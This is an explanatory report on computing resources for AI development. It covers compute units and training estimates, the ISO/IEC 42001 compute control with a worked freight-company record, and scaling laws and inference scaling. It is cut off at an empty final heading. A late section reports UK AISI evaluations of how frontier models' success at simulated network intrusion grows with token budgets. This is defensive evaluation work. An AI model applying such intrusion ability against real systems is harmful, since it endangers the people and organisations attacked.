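# Computing resources and the continual improvement of AI systems

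## What computing resources are and where AI developers use them

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers use it to try out research ideas, train models, answer users' requests and check how the models behave. They use it again for each new version as they continue to improve their systems. How much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute affect how quickly its systems improve. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have used the amount of compute to decide which models to scrutinise. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, calls for organisations to document their computing resources.

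An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular way. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Most of the arithmetic involved can run in parallel. AI chips are processors that do parallel arithmetic especially well. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, rates them far above ordinary processors for this work. Analysts often compare other AI chips with the H100 from the US company Nvidia.

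### Units of compute

People use the word "compute" for several quantities. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the amount of computation in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Nvidia's A100 chip, in an example from Heim and Koessler, can do 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

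Multiplying chips by time gives chip-hours or chip-days. A job that runs on 128 chips for two days uses 256 chip-days. These units measure how many chips a job used and for how long, but not how much arithmetic the chips did. An old chip does much less arithmetic in an hour than a new one.

Analysts add up fleets of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a data set from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed in low-precision 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

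Peak speed is a crude basis for comparison. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H800 matches the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly, both to and from memory and between chips. The H800 still counts as a full H100. Counting in H100 equivalents can also understate growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for capacity in raw operations.

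Installed capacity is also measured by electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A standard server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its data. That is 1.82 times what the chips alone need. Cooling and other loads add about 8% in an efficient data centre, for a total of roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Elsewhere Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's demand by multiplying chip power by 2.5, which would give 1.75 kilowatts per H100. A figure in gigawatts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers the chips, the servers or the whole building.

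### How much compute a training run takes

For a language model, a short formula gives the approximate size of a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four operations and brings the total to six. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count each time. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. The omitted part grows with the length of the text.

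Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in training, so 10,000 of them peak at about 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. At 40% of peak, the run takes about 2.3 million seconds, or 26 days. The table gives the same run in each of the units, with the cost at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

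| Quantity | The example run |
|---|---|
| Work | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Speed achieved | 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Use over time | 6.3 million H100-hours |
| Capacity | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power, including cooling | about 14 megawatts |
| Rental cost | $9.5 million to $19 million |

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts it at around 30% to 50% for large training runs. If utilisation in the example fell from 40% to 20%, the work in FLOP would stay the same, but the run would take nearly 53 days and use twice as many chip-hours.

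The formula needs a further adjustment for the many models that are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the formula counts only the active parameters, the ones that a given token uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Transformer Math*, a blogger's collection of worked problems, gives 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP for the run. DeepSeek used 2.79 million H800-hours, which could have delivered 1.52 × 10^25 FLOP at the chip's 8-bit peak, so utilisation was about 22%. Measured against the lower 16-bit peak, utilisation for the same run is 33%, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which number format it assumes.

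When a developer publishes little more than chip-time, analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware. ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of chip-time on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI multiplies that by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Although the utilisation is a guess, Epoch AI expects such an estimate to be right within a factor of three. That is less than a year's growth in training compute, which Heim and Koessler put at about fourfold a year since 2010. The margin grows to a factor of about 30 when the training time and the hardware are also guesses, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.

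### One improvement cycle

Before committing to a large training run for a new version of a model, researchers test ideas by training models of various sizes, generate artificial training data, and train some models that are never released. This work costs more than the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training runs at three companies by converting the estimated FLOP of each released model to chip-hours and pricing those hours. They then compared the result with each company's total spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024. They accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

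These percentages have wide error bars. MiniMax's drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is very uncertain. The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so exploration probably has a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Still, all three companies used most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, despite differing greatly in size and business. A model with a small final run can therefore still be expensive to develop. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller.

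In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The formula above gives how much compute this takes. Developers track progress by the model's loss, a measure of prediction error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

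Reinforcement learning then teaches the raw model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and generating text keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% for pretraining, and their appendix has a lower range of 1% to 10%. Each FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore takes more chip-hours than a FLOP of pretraining.

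In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for leaving out compute used after pretraining, since it usually added only about 1% to the total. That argument is weaker now. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pretraining once made up 90% to 99% of training compute, but that developers now also use significant amounts to train models to reason, to generate synthetic data and for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Even so, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements collected in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That ceiling is about eleven times the figure in the worked example.

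Evaluation uses inference, the running of a trained model. The developer tests the model's abilities and safety, and each token takes only a forward pass, or about two FLOP per active parameter. Serving customers also uses inference, on a far larger scale. The 100-billion-parameter model from the example needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the compute used to train it could process 45 trillion tokens for users, three times the number in its training data. A popular model can process more than that. Even so, serving need not be the largest item in a developer's budget. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

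Monitoring adds to the compute needed to serve AI models. Developers run classifiers that look for misuse and other models that check what AI agents are doing, so monitoring takes more compute as use grows. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI has estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads.

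The current model helps to produce its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems do a growing part of this work, and the coding agents that do it use inference compute inside the company. Some customer traffic also becomes training data. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, with one category for such traffic and another for idle capacity: spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

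Sources differ on where training ends and inference begins. Dean and Larsen class the practice attempts of reinforcement learning as internal inference, while Denain and Wu count them as part of the training run. Two accurate reports about the same company could therefore show quite different shares of computing for training.

### Why compute can be counted

Data and researchers also matter to this cycle, but nobody has a good unit for their quality. Two collections of 15 trillion tokens go into the formula as the same number, even if one produces a much better model. A company can count its researchers, but a headcount is a poor measure of their judgement. Compute is easier to count because it requires physical goods, which leave evidence that analysts can cross-check.

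Few firms make AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI judges that including smaller makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel would not change the total much. Exact sales figures are often secret, so Epoch AI bases its numbers on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

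The chips are also expensive, and the spending shows up in company accounts. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The chips also need buildings and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle. It can supply its computing equipment with about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Researchers find such sites in satellite images, but they miss many. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

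Analysts can estimate a developer's chips from its power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how to do this for OpenAI, which has given annual figures for its power capacity but no list of its chips. Because OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, analysts can assume that it added them in the same mix that Nvidia sold each year, then divide the added megawatts by the power that each type of chip needs in its server.

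Heim and Koessler stress two further advantages of using a training run's compute as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. The cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm the amount without learning the developer's methods.

Estimates of computing resources are less certain for single developers than for the world, because the company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity. Google owns a vast number of chips, but it rents some to other firms and uses some for its other products, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has only part of the total. Epoch AI considers its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory among its least certain.

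## What management standards ask organisations to record about computing resources

An organisation can know far more about its own computing resources than any outside analyst, provided that somebody records the information. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for such a record. This voluntary standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation develops or uses AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services, so both a hospital that buys an AI scheduling tool and a company that trains its own models can follow it.

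National and regional bodies have since adopted the standard. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text in full. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Standards bodies in 34 countries then had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies in those countries do not have to follow the standard unless a contract or a law requires it.

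### How the clauses and controls work

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain the requirements, which use the word "shall". They cover planning, resources, operation, evaluation and improvement, under the same headings as ISO's other management standards. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for limiting risk. Annex B gives guidance on each control, mostly using "should" or "can".

To choose its controls, an organisation assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them and works out which controls it needs. It compares these with Annex A to check that it has not left out any necessary controls. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Management approves the resulting plan and accepts any remaining risk.

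Under this procedure, an organisation can exclude any control in Annex A, including the one on computing resources, if it can justify doing so. It must consider the guidance in Annex B, but it need not follow it or explain why it has not. A company could therefore accept the control on computing resources, leave out half the suggested contents of the record and still conform to the standard.

### The compute control, item by item

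Control A.4.5 requires an organisation to "document information about the system and computing resources utilized for the AI system". The control gives no further detail, but the matching guidance, B.4.5, lists four kinds of information that the record can include.

*Resource requirements* come first. The guidance's example is making sure that a system can run on a device with limited resources. Memory is often the limit. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored in a 16-bit format, takes up 6 gigabytes before it processes anything, which is too much for many phones and cheap sensors. Customers may need this information too, and guidance B.8.2 lists the necessary computational resources as something an organisation can tell users.

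The second item is *location*, which may be the organisation's own premises, the cloud or the edge (on or near the devices that collect the data). Location affects who can reach the data and who repairs the machines. An organisation that rents computing depends on a supplier, and clause 8.1 requires it to control outside services relevant to its management system. A company that sends requests to another firm's model may know little more than the data centre's region. It can still record that and the supplier's name, since the resources covered include those that third parties provide.

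*Processing resources* include network and storage as well as chips. A list of chips alone can mislead, because a firm that doubles its chips but keeps the same slow link to its document archive may process few extra documents.

The last item is the *impact of the hardware*, which covers both financial and environmental impact. Both manufacturing and using the hardware can affect the environment. Guidance B.5.5, on effects on society, mentions greenhouse gas emissions and effects on water, land, flora and fauna, but Clause 4.1 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. Neither passage gives a method for calculating environmental impact. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), has sections on carbon accounting, estimation versus measurement,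 and electronic waste.

None of the four items specifies a unit, so a firm can describe its resources in chips, chip-hours, megawatts or plain words. It can also leave out how much compute it used to train a model. As a result, two conforming records may be impossible to compare.

### Computing resources for continual improvement

After the list, B.4.5 adds that "different resources can be required to allow continual improvement of AI systems". It briefly explains that development, deployment and operation can have different needs.

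Training a model can take much more memory than running it. Running a model in a 16-bit format takes two bytes of memory for each parameter. Training all its parameters by a common method takes about 16, because the chip must also store the direction in which each parameter should change, running averages of past changes and a more precise copy of the parameters. A machine that runs a model easily may therefore be unable to retrain it. Deploying a new version can also take extra memory. A careful organisation tests the new version on the machines that will run it, and may keep the old one loaded in case the new one fails, so for a short time it needs room for both.

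ISO/IEC 5338, a companion standard on the life cycle of AI systems, explains why an organisation might need to retrain a model. India's edition is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the data it receives changes (data drift) or the right answer changes (concept drift). For an invoice reader, data drift occurs when suppliers adopt a new layout, and concept drift occurs when the accounts department starts to classify the same invoices differently. Project planners also need to allow for long periods of experimental training before a model is acceptable. ISO/IEC 5338 recommends documenting experiments so that nobody has to repeat them, which saves computing time as well as labour.

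ISO/IEC 42001 defines "continual improvement" as "recurring activity to enhance performance". According to a note, performance can refer to the results of using AI systems or to the results of the management system. These two meanings are easy to confuse, and readers are supposed to tell from context which is meant.

In clause 10.1, "continual improvement" refers to the management system, which consists of things like risk assessments, audits and assigned responsibilities. The clause requires an organisation to keep improving that system's suitability, adequacy and effectiveness. B.4.5 uses the term for the AI system itself, and an organisation only has to consider that improvement can need different resources. A company could therefore meet clause 10.1 without ever changing its model, for instance by giving staff a better way to report errors. It could also retrain its model every week and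 still breach the clause, if its managers never improved how they handle AI risks.

Clause 7.1 requires an organisation to determine and provide the resources for continual improvement of its management system, so it does not oblige the organisation to buy chips for a better model. Pressure to improve the model comes instead from control A.6.2.6, which calls for performance monitoring, repairs and updates. According to its guidance, monitoring can reveal a need for retraining.

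A third term, "continuous learning" or "continual learning", adds to the confusion. ISO/IEC 42001 takes much of its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022). That standard defines continuous learning as training an AI system in small steps while it is in operation, which is one technical way to update a model. A firm that retrains its model four times a year and replaces the old version each time is improving its AI system without continuous learning.

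Other standards require organisations to improve the AI system itself. *Statement 25* of an Australian government standard covers continuous improvement. Its requirements for public agencies include setting up feedback channels and tracking model versions to compare performance over time.

### Whether the standards single compute out

Control A.4.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a general record of resources, and four further controls, including A.4.5 on computing resources, call for information about particular kinds. Together, these controls suggest that the standard does not treat compute as a special source of risk, although A.4.5 read alone might give that impression.

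| Control | Resource | Topics in the guidance | Wording of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.4.3 | Data | 10 | "should include" |
| A.4.4 | Tooling, such as algorithms and evaluation methods | 7 | "can include" |
| A.4.5 | System and computing resources | 4 | "can include" |
| A.4.6 | People and their skills | 4 | "can include" |

The guidance on data is longer and more firmly worded than the guidance on any other resource. Data also has a separate group of five controls on matters such as quality and origin, while compute has no such group. Hardware also appears in the guidance on tooling, so a firm could reasonably list its servers under either tooling or computing resources.

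B.4.5 is the only part of the resource guidance to mention continual improvement. This does little to set compute apart, because the guidance on people similarly says that different resources can be necessary at different stages of a system's life. ISO/IEC 5338 treats infrastructure as even less distinctive. For managing infrastructure, it refers organisations to two general standards for systems and software and adds nothing about AI. Its guidance on managing staff does add that AI brings in new roles, such as data scientist.

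The compute control also sets no upper or lower limit on an organisation's compute, whereas some laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain amount. The general guidance on resources comes closest to attaching a consequence to the record, since it advises organisations to revise the system's design or deployment requirements if the record shows that a necessary resource is unavailable.

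The main American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats compute much the same way. It sets out desirable outcomes under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's official crosswalk matches each outcome with related parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The guidance on computing resources appears in three places.

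The first is Govern 1.6, under which an organisation has mechanisms for keeping an inventory of its AI systems. The crosswalk pairs it with all five parts of the ISO resource guidance. The match is loose, because a firm could list every AI system it uses without recording which computers any of them runs on. The crosswalk also pairs the same five parts with Map 2.1, which covers defining a system's tasks and the methods it uses for them.

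Measure 2.12 is the only place where NIST's crosswalk lists computing resources without data, tooling or people. The measure concerns the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models, rather than how capable or dangerous a model is.

The crosswalk also partly separates the two meanings of continual improvement. Manage 4.2 calls for measurable improvement activities as part of updates to AI systems. NIST matches it with the ISO guidance on testing and operation and with the results of management review, but not with clause 10.1. However, NIST does list clause 10.1 beside Manage 2.2, which concerns sustaining the value of AI systems already in use.

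ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary, so it does not specify anything for organisations to record. Its introduction lists advances in computing capacity first among the developments that made AI practical, followed by cheaper computation, plentiful data, inexpensive online courses and better algorithms. The standard also has sections on cloud and edge computing and on pools of hardware, which B.4.5 cites for further detail.

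### From a record to something managers watch

A list of servers is of little use if nobody consults it. Other clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 can bring the list into regular use, but most do so only if the organisation decides that compute matters.

An organisation can first record its computing needs during planning. When it sets an objective for its AI, clause 6.2 requires it to determine what resources the objective will need, who is responsible and how to evaluate the results. An objective to halve reading errors by the end of the year would therefore need an estimate of the computing time for retraining and testing.

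Clause 6.3 requires an organisation to plan changes to its management system, such as moving responsibility for servers from one department to another. A change of hardware fits better under clause 8.1, which requires the organisation to control planned changes in operation and review unintended ones. If the change is significant, clause 8.2 also requires a new risk assessment. An annex lists defective components as a source of risk, along with the transfer of a trained model from one system to another, since a model may behave differently on new hardware.

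Clause 9.1 goes furthest towards requiring measurement as well as a record, but it lets the organisation decide what to monitor, how and when. The organisation must keep evidence of the results. A firm that chooses to track processing time per page, for example, will build up a series of figures. Clause 9.3 then requires top management to review trends in those figures at planned intervals and decide on improvements. Internal auditors check whether the firm follows its own rules, and clause 10.2 requires it to correct any failure. If a firm leaves compute out of its measurements, it can have an accurate record of its computing resources that top management never sees.

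### An example record

Suppose a freight company with 500 employees uses an AI system to read delivery notes and customs forms. The company has adapted a freely available model with 3 billion parameters. The system reads 40,000 pages a day, at about 2,000 tokens a page, on two graphics cards in the company's own building. Every quarter, the company retrains the model on 60,000 pages that its staff have corrected.

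Reading a day's pages takes 2 × (3 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^7) = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. If each card achieves 10^13 FLOP/s in practice, one card would take about 13 hours and two would take less than seven. For retraining, the model goes through the corrected pages three times, for a total of 360 million tokens. This takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^8) = 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or about six hours on an H100 at 30% utilisation. The company tries five settings and keeps the best, so it needs about 30 hours.

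The company's own cards have 24 gigabytes of memory each. That is plenty for running the model, which takes up 6 gigabytes, but retraining needs at least 48. The company therefore rents an H100, which has 80. Its record might look like this:

| Item in B.4.5 | Daily operation | Quarterly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Resource requirements | 6 GB of memory for the model | at least 48 GB of memory |
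| Location | the company's own server room | a cloud provider's data centre in Germany |
| Processing, network and storage | two 24 GB cards; 4 TB of disk for recent pages | one H100 for 30 hours; upload of 60 GB of page images |
| Impact of the hardware | about 1,300 kilowatt-hours a quarter | about 42 kilowatt-hours and $45 to $90 in rent a quarter |

The electricity figures assume that the office server draws 600 watts day and night, and that the rented H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of its host server and cooling. Retraining involves about 75% as much arithmetic as three months of operation but uses only about a thirtieth of the electricity, because the H100 is faster and always busy, while the office server runs all night even when there are no pages to read. If the company wants to save energy, it should look for savings in the office server before it cuts back on retraining.

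An auditor could start by asking whether one card could do the whole day's work if the other failed. At 40,000 pages a day it could, in about 13 hours. At 80,000 it would need almost 27 hours, so the company would fall behind. The auditor could also ask whether anybody tracks the number of pages and who would order a third card.

The company trains the model in the cloud on an H100 and runs it in its server room on another kind of card. Has it tested the new version on the server room's cards, or only in the cloud? Every quarter it also sends the cloud provider 60,000 pages of customs forms, which contain names and addresses. Does the company's impact assessment cover that transfer, and what has the provider agreed to do with the pages afterwards?

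The auditor could also ask how the company decides when to retrain. Retraining on a fixed date each quarter is simple, but a new customs form could cause errors a week after retraining. If the company monitors errors, the auditor could ask what error rate would lead it to retrain early, and whether it could rent an H100 at short notice.

Finally, the auditor could check the record against the cloud provider's invoices. If the invoices show 200 hours of H100 time in a quarter instead of 30, the record may be out of date, or someone may be training a model that isn't in the record. The auditor could not object to the 200 hours themselves, because the standard sets no limit. The auditor also could not fault the company just for leaving out the electricity figures, unless the company's own rules required them.

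## How added computing power and better methods improve a model

Even a company with a complete record of its computing resources can't always tell how much twice as many chips would improve its model, because that depends partly on how it uses them. A developer can pretrain a larger model on more data, train the model more with reinforcement learning, or run more inference with the finished model on each task. Pretraining and reinforcement learning use compute once per model, while longer inference uses more compute on every task. Better methods and data also let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Compute and methods have improved together for years, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each.

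### Pretraining and the scaling law

Pretraining lowers a model's loss. For each token in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 15% would have a loss of about 1.9.

The standard scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

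L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict text. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

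Returns diminish because the exponents are well below 1. If a is 0.3, doubling the number of parameters removes 19% of the size penalty. The next doubling adds twice as many parameters but removes only 19% of what is left. Halving the penalty takes about ten times as many parameters. Enlarging the model does not reduce the data penalty, so the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b until the developer adds data.

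Developers therefore increase both. Training compute is about 6ND, and if a and b are equal, the best use of a growing compute budget is to increase N and D in the same proportion. The reducible loss, which is the part above E, then falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −a/2, or −0.15 in this example. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an exponent of 0.154 from a 2022 study and found 0.093 in their own experiments, which used different data. With 0.154, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so a reducible loss of 1.0 falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.35. Halving it takes 90 times the compute, or about 1,700 times if the exponent is 0.093.

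In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that a model's loss falls along power laws as compute, data and model size grow. The laws held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could use cheap small models to predict how an expensive large one would perform. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the paper's influence to the breadth of that range. Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that developers with more compute should enlarge the model much faster than the data set.

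In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the number of parameters and the amount of training data should grow equally. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, they could train it on four times the data, and it performed better. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the 2020 error to several causes, including the small size of the 2020 models and parameter counts that left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes leaving them out as the usual practice.

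Developers now deliberately depart from the 2022 rule by training smaller models on more text. Such a model takes more compute to train to a given loss but less to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that this is why frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the 2022 rule.

The scaling law assumes that a developer can always get fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) examines what happens when fresh text runs out. It converts tokens derived from an existing collection into an equivalent number of fresh ones, and finds that the derived tokens become less effective as training goes on. With a fixed collection of text, more compute therefore improves a model even less than the scaling law suggests.

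Lower loss does not always mean greater ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that pretrained models sometimes score lower on benchmarks than models trained with less compute, but that the best scores developers reach after further training rise much more consistently with pretraining compute. Pretraining seems to set what a model could do, and later training determines how much of that it can do in practice.

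Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how training compute relates to ability across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. After allowing for release date and developer, ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. That would take a model from 50% correct to about 69%, but one at 90% only to about 95%.

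### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), so outsiders have no formula for its returns like the one for pretraining. Besides compute, the developer needs a reliable way to grade tasks and a supply of tasks of suitable difficulty, since a model learns little from tasks that it always solves or never solves.

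Indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models brought large gains. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The timing does not prove that reasoning models caused the change, and these models also use more computing power to answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, at a substantially higher cost per answer.

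### More inference per task

A trained model can often get further on a task if it works for longer. Without any change to its parameters, it can reason at greater length, run code, find its mistakes and start again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much this adds. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), it ran five benchmarks on three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 line, all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

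The researchers raised the limits in three ways. They gave each attempt a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When an attempt grew too long for the model to take in at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the system told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

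| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
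| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are not directly comparable, because the budget rose 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam and less than twofold for SWE-Bench Pro. The gains in software work were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a public summary of the research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

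Some of the larger figures are not very reliable. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so solving one more adds about 8 points. The scoring was also generous, since an attempt succeeded if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when it was told whether it was right, but only 9 when it wasn't told. Someone asking a new question usually can't tell the model which of its answers is correct, so the 9-point gain is closer to ordinary use.

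The gains in cybersecurity were steadier. AISI gave ten models 71 tasks that involve breaking into a test system to find hidden text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that, in an earlier round of tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10.

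A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. It also estimates that the best models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours.

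Performance eventually levels off, at least on some tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues later tested five models on one of its scenarios, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Two levelled off within 100 million tokens. The older, Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently lacked the ability to go further, while the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

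Training and inference complement each other. Newer models gained more from large inference budgets than older ones did, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Extra inference on a single task also takes little compute compared with training. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would use about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, roughly a millionth of its training compute.

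### Effective compute

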